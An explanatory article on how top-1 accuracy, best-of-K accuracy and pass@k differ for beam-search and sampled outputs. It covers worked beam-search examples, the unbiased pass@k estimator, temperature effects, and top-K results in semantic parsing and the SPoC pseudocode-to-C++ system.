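# Best-of-K Accuracy for Beam-Search and Sampled Outputs, and How It Differs from Top-1 Accuracy

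## Beam search, candidate lists and the two scores

Top-1 accuracy and best-of-K accuracy are two ways of scoring a system that can give several outputs for one input. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the system's first-ranked output, or its only output, is correct. Best-of-K accuracy is the share on which at least one of K outputs is correct. Researchers report both for systems that write programs, database queries, mathematical formulas or logical forms (formal notations for the meaning of a sentence), where an output is usually either right or wrong. The two scores can differ widely, and how to interpret the difference depends on how the outputs were generated.

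### From token probabilities to a ranked list

Most of these systems are sequence models. A sequence model builds its output one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the input x and the tokens already written. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

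P(y₁, y₂, …, y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

That product does not measure correctness. A highly probable output is a typical one, as Aboulalaâ points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), and it may still be wrong. If probability tracked correctness perfectly, any list containing a right answer would have one in first place, and the two scores would be equal.

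A decoding method turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises a choice. Random sampling draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so a second run on the same input can give a different output. Practitioners often sharpen or flatten the probabilities first with a setting called temperature. Finding the most probable output with certainty would require checking every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ outputs of length ten.

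Beam search is a compromise between greedy decoding and exhaustive search, which is infeasible. It keeps b partial outputs, where b is the beam width. At each step it extends each one with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies its probability by that of the new token, and keeps the b most probable results. It stops when those outputs have reached an end marker or a length limit. With b = 1, beam search is greedy decoding.

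Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, works through a small example with the vocabulary {a, b, c}, three-token outputs and a beam width of 2. The first token is a, b or c with probabilities 0.50, 0.05 and 0.45. (Cho prints 0.15 for b, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.10; changing it to 0.05 corrects the sum without affecting the rest of the example.) The beam keeps a and c. After a, the next token is a, b or c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3; after c, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Of the six two-token candidates, the beam keeps (c, a) and (c, b). The last token is a, b or c with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after (c, a), and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 after (c, b).

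| Step | Candidates, with probabilities | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 0.50; c 0.45; b 0.05 | a; c |
| 2 | ca 0.2025; cb 0.2025; aa 0.20; ab 0.15; ac 0.15; cc 0.045 | ca; cb |
| 3 | caa 0.14175; cbc 0.1215; cba 0.081; cab 0.0405; cac 0.02025; cbb 0 | caa; cbc |

The search ends with a list of two sequences, with (c, a, a) ranked first and (c, b, c) second. Real systems get their lists the same way. *Graph-to-SFILES* (2024), for example, uses beam search to design control structures for industrial processes, and its top-k predictions are the finished beams in order of joint probability.

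These are not the model's two most probable outputs. Greedy decoding on the same numbers picks a at every step and produces (a, a, a) with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18, higher than anything in the beam's list. The beam dropped (a, a) at the second step because its probability was 0.20 and two other candidates had 0.2025. A wider beam can therefore return an output that is less probable under the model, and Cho advises trying several widths on held-out data.

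Each extra token multiplies an output's probability by a number no greater than 1, so ranking by raw probability favours short outputs. Implementations commonly rank by a length-normalised score instead. This can change which candidate ranks first, and therefore top-1 accuracy, even if the list contains the same candidates.

According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient in practice, and sampling is now more common for open-ended text. Aboulalaâ writes that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems as of 2026. It remains well suited to tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as translation and speech recognition. With either method, the outputs for one input form a candidate list, which is ranked if it comes from beam search but not if it consists of random samples.

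### Scoring the list

For each input, r is the rank of the first correct candidate in the list. If the list contains no correct candidate, r is infinite. Top-1 accuracy is the share of inputs with r = 1, and best-of-K accuracy is the share with r ≤ K.

Suppose a system returns five ranked candidates for each of 100 inputs, with this result:

| Place of the correct output | Inputs | Running total |
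|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 |
| Second | 15 | 75 |
| Third to fifth | 10 | 85 |
| Absent from the list | 15 | – |

Top-1 accuracy is 60%, best-of-2 accuracy is 75% and best-of-5 accuracy is 85%. The 25-point gap between top-1 and best-of-5 accuracy comes from 25 inputs for which the list contained a right answer but the system ranked a wrong one first. Better ordering could in principle fix these 25 of the system's 40 first-answer failures, but not the other 15, because their lists contain no right answer.

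Someone who sees only the first output gets a correct one 60 times in 100. Raising that to 85 would require a way of choosing one candidate from the list, called a selector, that always picks a correct answer when there is one. The evaluation reaches 85 because it uses the answer key to check the candidates.

Any input that counts towards top-1 also counts towards best-of-K, so on the same list, best-of-K accuracy can never be below top-1 accuracy and can never fall as K grows. But best-of-K accuracy can be lower than top-1 accuracy when the top-1 score comes from greedy decoding and the best-of-K score comes from a separate beam or from random samples. If the correct output in Cho's example is (a, a, a), greedy decoding gets it right, while the width-2 beam gets it wrong even when both of its candidates count. Comparing scores in this way also changes both the number of candidates and the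 decoder, so the difference between the scores cannot show how much each contributed.

### Older uses in speech and vision

Speech recognition systems were using lists like these decades ago. A recogniser would pass its N most plausible transcripts, the N-best list, to a second component with more knowledge of language, which chose among them. In *Combining Knowledge Sources to Reorder N-Best Speech Hypothesis Lists*, Rayner, Carter and colleagues used 1,001 spoken queries about air travel from a December 1993 evaluation. The recogniser's first transcript was correct for about 66% of the queries (top-1 accuracy). The correct transcript was in the top five for about 81% (best-of-5 accuracy) and in the top ten for about 84% (best-of-10 accuracy). These figures are close to those in the invented example.

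Speech researchers usually count wrong words instead of wrong sentences, and call the error rate of the best candidate in each list the oracle error. *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* notes that this error falls as the recogniser saves more hypotheses. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, reports a word error rate of 6.02% for greedy decoding on a standard set of English recordings, 4.44% for the best of 16 candidates and 3.53% for the best of 128. Novosad sampled those candidates from a wide first-pass search because the top entries of a single beam may differ in only a few tokens.

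In image classification, the extra guesses made up for incomplete labels. The ImageNet challenge was an annual competition, begun in 2010, in which algorithms sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits it with popularising top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Labelling every object in more than a million images was too expensive, so each image had one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and an algorithm could not determine which of the two to name. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers therefore allowed five guesses and counted an image as correct if any of them matched the label. They also computed top-1 error, found that it ranked the entries in the same order, and used only top-5 error from 2012 on.

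Top-5 in vision made up for an incomplete answer key, whereas the N-best figure in speech measured how much a later component might recover. Program and formula generation mostly resembles the speech case, since a correct third program does not make up for a wrong first one. But a strict key can affect the speech figures too. Rayner and colleagues also rescored their data with harmless variants counted as correct, such as "all of the" for "all the". The first-choice error fell from 33.7% to 28.8% and the ten-best error from 15.8% to 14.0%, so about 3 of the original 18 points between the two came from the strict key rather than bad ranking. Wherever a problem has several acceptable answers and the key lists only one, some of the gap between top-1 and best-of-K may also come from the key.

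### Three questions behind one number

"The system solves 85% of the problems" could mean that, for 85% of them, the model can produce a right answer, that the system puts that answer first, or that it does so every time.

Best-of-K accuracy gives only a lower limit on how often the model can produce a correct answer. A correct output may be missing from the list because the model gives it almost no probability, or because the search discarded it, as the beam discarded (a, a, a). Top-1 accuracy measures how often the first-ranked output is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) makes the same distinction for sampled outputs. It separates the chance that at least one sample in a set is correct from how often a vote among those samples returns the correct answer. The paper calls the difference the identifiability gap, meaning problems for which the model can generate the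 answer but the system cannot pick it out.

Neither score measures whether the system succeeds every time. This matters little for beam search on an identical input, since the method is deterministic and a second run gives the same list, but it matters a great deal for random sampling. Suppose model A always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while model B has a 60% chance of solving each problem on any one sample. On single samples, both average 60%. With two independent samples per problem, A's best-of-2 accuracy stays at 60% while B's rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%. The share of problems on which both samples are right is 60% for A and 0.6² = 36% for B. Despite B's higher best-of-2 accuracy, someone who needs the same task to work repeatedly would do better with A on the problems that A can solve. The chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over problems, is called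 pass^k.

### Names for the scores

The literature has several names for best-of-K accuracy. In work on semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into logical forms, *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog* (2019) defines top-5 accuracy as the share of utterances whose correct parse appears anywhere in the output of a width-5 beam. It also uses the term "oracle" for the top-5 result. *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022), which covers turning questions into database queries, reports "1-best" accuracy alongside "Oracle" accuracy. "Oracle" refers to a chooser who already knows the answer.

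For random samples, the usual terms are coverage and pass@k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one generated sample solves, and treats it as equivalent to pass@k in coding tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, averaged over problems. It is similar to top-K accuracy on a beam, but the two are not interchangeable because pass@k describes random draws and top-K accuracy describes a fixed ranked list.

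The letter k is confusing because it has several meanings. Cho and *Foundations of Large Language Models* both write K for the beam width, which is b here. In top-k sampling, the decoder draws each next token from the k most probable ones, and it may produce only one output. A system can run a beam of width 10 and report best-of-5 accuracy, or use top-k sampling with k = 40 and report pass@1.

"Best-of-N" needs the most care because it often names a procedure rather than a score. In *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) give the standard definition, which is to draw N responses, grade each with a reward model (a model that assigns a quality score to an output), and return the one with the highest grade. Since the user receives one answer, its accuracy is a top-1 accuracy for the combined system. It can be no higher than best-of-K accuracy on the same candidates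 with K = N, and it can be much lower. On the 100 inputs above, a reward model choosing among the five candidates could reach at most 85%, and a poor one could do worse than the original ranking's 60%.

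## Computing the score for beams and for random samples

Beam search returns one fixed, ranked list per problem, so the evaluator can compute best-of-K accuracy by counting the problems with a correct output in the top K. Random samples differ from run to run, so the evaluator has to estimate pass@k, which is a probability.

### Scoring a beam

The procedure for a beam has five steps:

1. Decode the input with beam width b.
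2. Keep the first K distinct outputs, where K is at most b.
3. Test each of them for correctness.
4. Give the problem a 1 if any of them is correct and a 0 otherwise.
5. Average over all problems.

In step 4, each problem's score is max(v₁, …, v_K), where v_i is 1 if the i-th candidate is correct and 0 otherwise.

One beam-search run at width b gives the score for every K up to b. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) trained a model that assigns yes/no labels to an input one at a time. They counted an output as correct only if every label matched. On a dataset with 14 labels, using a beam of width 10, the correct output ranked first for 23.5% of inputs, in the top two for 31.4%, in the top five for 45.2% and in the top ten for 56.8%.

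Fourteen yes/no labels allow only 16,384 outputs, so the researchers could also rank all of them exactly. This ranking gave the same scores as the beam at K = 1, 2 and 5, but a slightly lower score at K = 10 (56.7%), so finding more probable outputs does not guarantee a higher score.

In some evaluations, K and the beam width change together. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) tested a model that integrates mathematical functions. They report Fail@k, the share of problems with no correct answer among the k candidates, which is one minus best-of-k accuracy. They used a beam width of 10 by default and 50 for Fail@50. Going from Fail@10 to Fail@50 therefore changed the search as well as the number of candidates scored.

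Changing the search can remove a correct candidate. In Cho's three-letter example, the width-2 beam lost (a, a, a), the output that greedy decoding finds. A width of 3 recovers it because (a, a) stays in the beam after the second step. The final beam is then (a, a, a), (c, a, a) and (c, b, c), in that order. For each of these three outputs, the table shows whether the example would count as solved if that output were the correct one.

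| Correct output | b = 1, K = 1 | b = 2, K = 1 | b = 2, K = 2 | b = 3, K = 1 | b = 3, K = 2 | b = 3, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, a, a) | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (c, a, a) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (c, b, c) | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

A correct output found at one beam width can be missed at another, even with the same K. If (c, b, c) is correct, the width-2 beam finds it at K = 2, but the width-3 beam ranks it third and misses it at K = 2. As K increases, scores from one wide beam can only rise or stay flat, whereas scores from a separate beam for each K can also fall.

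Widening the beam often has little effect on the first answer after the first few increases. Buleshnyi and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 64 on their datasets. Accuracy was clearly worse at width 1 and levelled off near width 4.

### Estimating pass@k from samples

If one random sample solves a problem with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of this last probability over problems, which is difficult to compute because p is unknown.

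The simplest estimate is to draw k samples and check whether any is correct, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019 in their work on SPoC, a dataset for translating pseudocode into programs. This is very noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the method that is now standard. They were evaluating Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. Their procedure was:

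1. Draw n independent samples for a problem, with n at least as large as k. They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.
2. Test all n and count the correct ones, c.
3. Compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
4. Average over all problems.

The formula comes from counting the ways to choose k of the n samples. There are C(n, k) possible subsets, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong samples. A random subset therefore has no correct sample with probability C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and the estimate is 1 minus this probability. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every subset contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also defines the estimate as the probability that a randomly selected subset of k runs contains a success.

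Lee (2025), in *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4*, works through an example with n = 10 samples, of which c = 3 are correct. Pass@1 is 3/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 possible sets of five samples, and 21 of them contain only wrong samples, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Drawing the samples one at a time gives the same answer, since the chance of drawing five wrong ones in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083. If only one of the ten samples were correct, pass@5 would be 0.5, because half of all sets of five would include it.

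The estimate is unbiased, meaning that repeating the whole experiment many times with fresh samples would give results that average out to the true value. Any handful of k samples chosen in advance, such as the first k drawn, consists of independent draws, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The formula averages over all handfuls, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even though the handfuls overlap.

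Chen and colleagues prove it algebraically. The count c follows a binomial distribution, and C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) equals C(n − k, c). Substituting this into the expected value gives

E[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] = (1 − p)^k × Σ_i C(n − k, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − k − i) = (1 − p)^k

The sum runs over all the binomial probabilities for n − k draws, so it equals 1.

With n = 200 these binomial coefficients are too large to compute comfortably. Chen and colleagues rewrite the ratio as a product, which a program can multiply out term by term:

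C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × … × (1 − k/n)

In Lee's example this is (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10) = 0.083, as before.

Drawing more than k samples makes the estimate less variable. If p is 0.3 and k is 5, the estimate for a single problem has a standard deviation of 0.37 with five samples and 0.21 with ten. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, concludes that n should be at least 2k to 4k for the result to be stable enough.

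The formula cannot be used if k is larger than n. For this case, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, assume that the success probabilities of a benchmark's problems follow a smooth distribution, fit that distribution to the counts, and compute the score from the fitted distribution. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per problem. Using only ten attempts, they estimated the average of pass@1 through pass@60 with a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 when they used each problem's observed success rate directly. They still recommend the counting formula whenever n is at least k.

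### Why the shortcut comes out too low

Estimating p as the observed success rate c/n and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)^k can underestimate pass@k. With 3 correct samples in 10, this gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832 for pass@5 instead of 0.917.

This one comparison does not prove the shortcut wrong, because if p really is 0.3, then 0.832 is correct and the counting formula is too high this time. But the shortcut is wrong on average, as an example with only two samples shows. Suppose p = 0.5 and an evaluator draws two samples to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

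| Correct samples | Probability | Counting formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

On average, the counting formula gives the true value, while the shortcut gives one that is too low. The curve 1 − (1 − x)^k gets flatter as x rises, so an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it. Chen and colleagues point out that the shortcut amounts to drawing k samples and putting each one back, so the same wrong sample can come up twice, and the second time it adds no new chance of success.

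They found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the true value is 0.832, but the shortcut averages 0.760 with 10 samples, 0.803 with 25 and 0.818 with 50. A team using the shortcut could raise its reported score just by drawing more samples from the same model.

A different shortcut errs in the other direction: averaging the success rates over problems first and then applying the formula for k attempts. Chen and colleagues print three HumanEval problems that a 12-billion-parameter Codex solves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Working out each problem separately gives:

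| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to each element of a list | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sum the odd elements in even positions | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| Decode a string with cycled groups of letters | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Pass@k must be computed for each problem before averaging over problems. Starting from the average of 0.358 instead would give a pass@10 of 1 − 0.642¹⁰ = 0.988, far above the correct 0.631, because averaging first hides the fact that the third problem is still unlikely to be solved in ten attempts.

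### Why the two scores are not interchangeable

The counting formula is valid only if the model generates the n samples independently, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. The candidates in a beam are not independent. Suppose a beam of width 10 contains three correct candidates, in sixth, seventh and eighth place. Entering n = 10 and c = 3 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 0.917, but the beam's best-of-5 accuracy on this problem is 0 on every run. The formula calculates the chance that five candidates picked at random from the beam include a correct one, whereas a user would receive the top five.

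Beam candidates depend on each other because they compete for the same places in the beam and often start with the same tokens. Their token sequences are distinct but may differ very little. *Measuring Code Efficiency Optimization Capabilities with ACEOB* (2024) compared programs generated for the same task using CodeBLEU, a similarity score that accounts for code syntax. For the model CodeT5-large, similarity was above 83 out of 100 within beams of width 5 and 10, and below 62 within sets of samples.

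Random samples have the opposite weakness, because they can be identical. If a model gives 90% of its probability to one output, about 450 of 500 samples will be copies of it. Welleck and colleagues compared the two methods on integrals of simple exponential functions, with 500 candidates each. The samples contained only 14 distinct sequences, whereas beam search guarantees 500, and the beam solved more of the problems. Two methods given the same number of candidates can therefore try very different numbers of distinct outputs. The size of this difference depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are, and a model with a flatter distribution would repeat itself less.

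The scores differ even at K = 1. Top-1 accuracy for a beam measures whether the highest-ranked output is correct, while pass@1 measures how often a random sample is correct. If a model gives the correct output a probability of 0.6 and beam search ranks it first, the problem contributes 1 to top-1 accuracy but only 0.6 to pass@1.

### Duplicates and the test for correctness

Whether to remove duplicates depends on the method. A beam can contain duplicates because two token sequences can produce the same text, and two programs can differ only in spacing. Removing them makes sense if the score is meant to count different answers. Lower-ranked candidates then move into the first K, so the score can rise but never fall.

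With random samples, removing duplicates distorts the estimate, because how often programs repeat is evidence about p. If the three correct samples in Lee's example are copies of one program and the seven wrong samples are copies of another, removing duplicates leaves one correct program out of two. The pass@1 estimate then rises from 0.30 to 0.50, although the model has not changed. An evaluator may still want to know how often K *distinct* samples include a correct one, but that is a different score and can take many more than K draws to compute.

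Both scores also depend on how correctness is tested. Exact match accepts an output only if it is identical to a reference answer. This works for Buleshnyi and colleagues because each of their inputs has a single correct set of labels. For programs, exact match can reject correct answers, such as "return b + a" when the reference is "return a + b". Chen and colleagues argue that comparison with a reference cannot account for all the programs that do the same thing, so they count a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. Welleck and colleagues similarly accept any integral whose derivative matches the original function.

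Partial credit for similarity to a reference solution does not reliably separate right programs from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, between Codex's programs and the reference solutions. The scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

### Temperature

Temperature is usually the most important setting for random samples. At temperature T, the decoder raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. The lower the temperature, the more the samples concentrate on the most probable outputs.

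Spreading them out becomes riskier as outputs get longer. Aboulalaâ calculates that if 3% of the probability at each step falls on implausible tokens, an output of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and a single one can make everything after it go wrong. Decoders therefore often exclude the least probable tokens. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, in their case 95%. This cutoff also affects pass@k.

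Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a Codex model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute this to samples being more diverse at higher temperatures, since pass@k requires only one of the k samples to be correct.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, shows that this explanation is incomplete. For any single problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is largest when p is largest for every k, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for a hundred. The best temperature for a whole benchmark can change with k only because temperature affects p differently for different problems.

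Jeong illustrates this with an invented benchmark, half easy problems and half hard ones, and a temperature setting that runs from 0 to 1. As the setting rises from 0 to 1, the success probability falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on the easy problems and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on the hard ones. For a single attempt the best setting is 0, because the easy problems lose more than the hard ones gain. With ten attempts the easy problems are nearly safe at any setting, so it pays to help the hard ones, and the best setting is about 0.67. The scores at these two settings are:

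| Temperature setting | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5% | 97.2% |
| 0.67 | 37.5% | 99.0% |

An evaluator who tunes the temperature separately for each k will report 42.5% and 99.0%. Both numbers are correct, but no single temperature produces both. The temperature that gives 99.0% gives 37.5% on single attempts.

In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured these effects on four language models and three benchmarks, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success probability had a single peak, either at zero or at a higher temperature. They show mathematically that, at a given k, temperature matters most for questions that take roughly k samples to solve, because much easier questions are almost always solved at any temperature and much harder ones almost never are. Tuning the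 temperature for pass@100 therefore mostly means tuning it for questions with a success probability of around 1%.

In their experiments, each fixed temperature fell about 10% short of the best possible mixture of temperatures for at least some values of k. Choosing one temperature for each k recovered most of that loss. This is a good reason to tune the temperature, but it also means a score at a poorly chosen temperature can understate the model's ability.

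No rule for choosing the temperature holds in every case. Jeong constructs a second benchmark in which the best temperature falls from 1 for one attempt to 0.72 for three. *DOCE* (2024), a study of code generation, sampled 50 candidates per problem from a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate peaked at temperatures of 1.6 to 1.8 on two sets of basic programming problems, and at 1.2 to 1.4 on harder competition problems. These peaks are all well above the 0.8 that suited Codex at k = 100, so a temperature borrowed from another model or benchmark may be far from the best.

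Some published results pair scores from different temperatures. Chen and colleagues list Tabnine, a code-completion system, at 2.6% for pass@1 at temperature 0.4 and 7.6% for pass@100 at temperature 0.8. The 5-point difference comes partly from the 99 extra attempts and partly from the change in temperature, but a reader who isn't given the temperatures would attribute all of it to the extra attempts. The two scores alone don't show how much each change contributes. Separating the effects requires both scores at the same temperature.

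## Top-K scores in semantic parsing and pseudocode translation

Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a structure that a machine can execute, such as a database query or a call to a navigation service. An assistant usually executes only one parse, so top-1 accuracy describes what its user gets. Researchers have also reported top-K scores for years, mostly to find out how much choosing better among the candidates could improve accuracy, and some then tried to choose better.

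### The gap on assistant requests

Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog using Hierarchical Representations*, had crowdworkers write requests about navigation and events, and had annotators label each one with a tree. The resulting dataset, called TOP, has 44,783 annotated requests. The tree for "How far is the coffee shop" is:

`[IN:GET_DISTANCE How far is [SL:DESTINATION [IN:GET_RESTAURANT_LOCATION the [SL:TYPE_FOOD coffee ] shop ] ] ]`

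Labels starting with IN are intents (what the user wants done), and labels starting with SL are slots (the details). The assistant works from the inside out, so it first finds the coffee shop, then passes its location on as the destination, and then looks up the distance.

A parse counts as correct only if the whole tree matches the annotation. The best parser was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds the tree step by step and can produce only well-formed trees. Gupta and colleagues also tested sequence models that write the tree as a string of tokens, and reported top-K scores for two of them, a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (LSTM).

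| Parser | First parse | Any of 3 | Any of 5 | Errors removed by counting any of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNG | 78.51% | 90.21% | 92.48% | 65% |
| CNN | 75.87% | 88.08% | 90.21% | 59% |
| LSTM | 75.31% | 86.55% | 88.76% | 54% |

The RNNG's first parse was wrong for 21.49% of requests, and all of its top five parses were wrong for 7.52%. Counting a request as correct if any of the five is right removes 13.97 points of error, or 65% of the top-1 error. About 1,260 of the 9,042 test requests change from wrong to right, with no change to the parser.

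The RNNG's first-parse score comes from greedy decoding, while the other two scores come from separate beam searches of width 3 and 5. The change of decoder explains little of the gap, because the first parse was about as accurate with a width-5 beam as with greedy decoding.

In this table, the choice of K affects scores more than the choice of parser. The RNNG beats the LSTM by about 3 points at any K, but the LSTM's top-3 score is 8 points above the RNNG's top-1 score. Comparing one paper's top-3 score with another's top-1 score could easily lead a reader to pick the weaker parser.

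### What a reranker recovered

Gupta and colleagues suggested passing the list to a ranker with information about what the assistant can do. A year later, *Improving Semantic Parsing for Task Oriented Dialog* tested a simpler ranker on the same dataset. The team dropped requests that annotators had marked as unsupported, which left 8,191 for testing, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

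The team ran an RNNG with a beam of width 5. It also trained a language model on the correct trees from the training data, so that trees resembling them would score highly. A support vector machine then reordered the five candidates using this score and the beam's score. The team repeated the experiment with ELMo, which represents words in context.

| Which parse counts | RNNG | RNNG with ELMo |
|---|---|---|
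| First in the beam | 81.21% | 84.05% |
| The reranker's choice | 84.26% | 86.30% |
| Either of the first two | 89.99% | 91.53% |
| Any of the five | 93.20% | 95.04% |

The reranker gained 3 of the 12 points between the accuracy of the first parse and that of the best of five, or about a quarter of the gap. With ELMo, it gained about a fifth. For the plain RNNG, 8.8 of the 12 points came from requests whose correct parse ranked second. If the right choice were always made between its first two parses, the plain RNNG would do better than the team's best system, which combined seven parsers with ELMo and reranking and reached 87.25%.

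A better ranker might close some of the other three quarters of the gap. This one had only two numbers for each parse, and the team thought that more features would help. But some of the gap may be impossible to close, because people disagree about the right tree. Gupta and colleagues report that the first two annotators gave identical trees for only 63% of requests. A third annotator settled most of the rest, and the team discarded requests on which all three differed. For some requests, the "correct" parse is therefore the one that two out of three people chose, and a parser that ranks the third person's choice first gets no credit.

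Context can settle some of these cases. *Improving Top-K Decoding for Non-Autoregressive Semantic Parsing via Intent Conditioning* (Oh, Goel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "avoid bridges on my route", which is a request to change the route if the user has already set one, and a request for new directions otherwise. No parser could choose reliably between these meanings from the words alone, but a later component with access to the user's route status could choose easily, provided that both parses are on the list.

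### Top-K as a test of the list

Oh and colleagues used top-3 accuracy to test whether a non-autoregressive parser produced useful lists of candidate parses. Such parsers generate all output tokens at once, which saves time but rules out ordinary beam search. Earlier ones predicted several output lengths and produced one parse for each, but many of these were cut-off or padded copies of the best parse. Oh and colleagues had their parser predict the main intent first and then produce a parse for each possible intent.

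On TOP, the older method's first parse was correct 82.61% of the time, and at least one of its three parses was correct 83.62% of the time, a gain of 1 point. The new method scored 83.12% and 86.00%. An ordinary parser that generates one token at a time scored 83.44% and 87.34%, but its beam search took 6.7 times as long on a CPU. The first-parse scores are within 1 point of each other, so top-1 accuracy alone would have missed most of the difference between the methods' lists of three parses.

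A parser can be more accurate on its first parse and still have a lower top-K score. The ordinary parser in this study is 5 points higher than the 2018 RNNG in top-1 accuracy but 3 points lower in top-3 accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have filtered the test requests differently.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *A Streaming Approach For Efficient Batched Beam Search*, used an oracle score to check what their faster search, which drops unpromising candidates early, had lost. On ATIS, a set of flight-booking requests, a full beam of width 10 and the pruned beam both scored 86.6 for the first parse on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When an oracle picked the best parse in each list, the full beam scored 91.2 and the pruned beam 90.2. Pruning therefore made no difference to the score for someone who uses only the first parse, but it lowered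 the best score that reranking could reach by one point. This loss did not recur on GEO, a smaller set of questions about geography, where the pruned beam's oracle score was slightly higher than the full beam's (89.6 against 89.3).

Both papers use the top-K score to study the search method, and neither shows that a user would receive the better parse.

### SPoC: choosing with one set of tests and scoring with another

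Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that had to make the choice itself. Its task was to translate pseudocode into C++. The dataset has 18,356 programs that solve 677 programming-contest problems, with an average of 14.7 lines each. Crowdworkers described the code line by line, for example writing "set min_i to i" for `int min_i = i;`. Each problem comes with public tests, which the system may run, and hidden tests, which it never sees. The system works as follows:

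1. For each line of pseudocode, beam search with a width of 100 produces 100 candidate lines of code.
2. The system builds a program by taking one candidate for each line, starting with the most probable combination.
3. It compiles the program and runs it on the public tests. This counts as one trial.
4. If the program fails, the system tries another combination, broadly in order of probability. It stops when a program passes every public test or when it has used up its budget of B trials.
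5. It submits one final program, which succeeds only if it passes both the public and the hidden tests.

With 100 candidates for each line, a 15-line program has 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, possible combinations, so a budget of 100 trials covers almost none of them. Searching still helps, because one bad line is enough to ruin a program. The first candidate for a line was correct 84–87% of the time, but the first candidates for all lines were correct in only 18.2% of programs in the test set of new problems and 32.0% in the test set of pseudocode from new annotators.

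With 100 trials, the overall success rate rose to 44.7%. The paper gives the starting rate as 25.6% in the abstract and 24.6% in the body. The second figure is more likely to be right, since the rates on the two test sets were 17.8% and 30.7%, which average about 24%.

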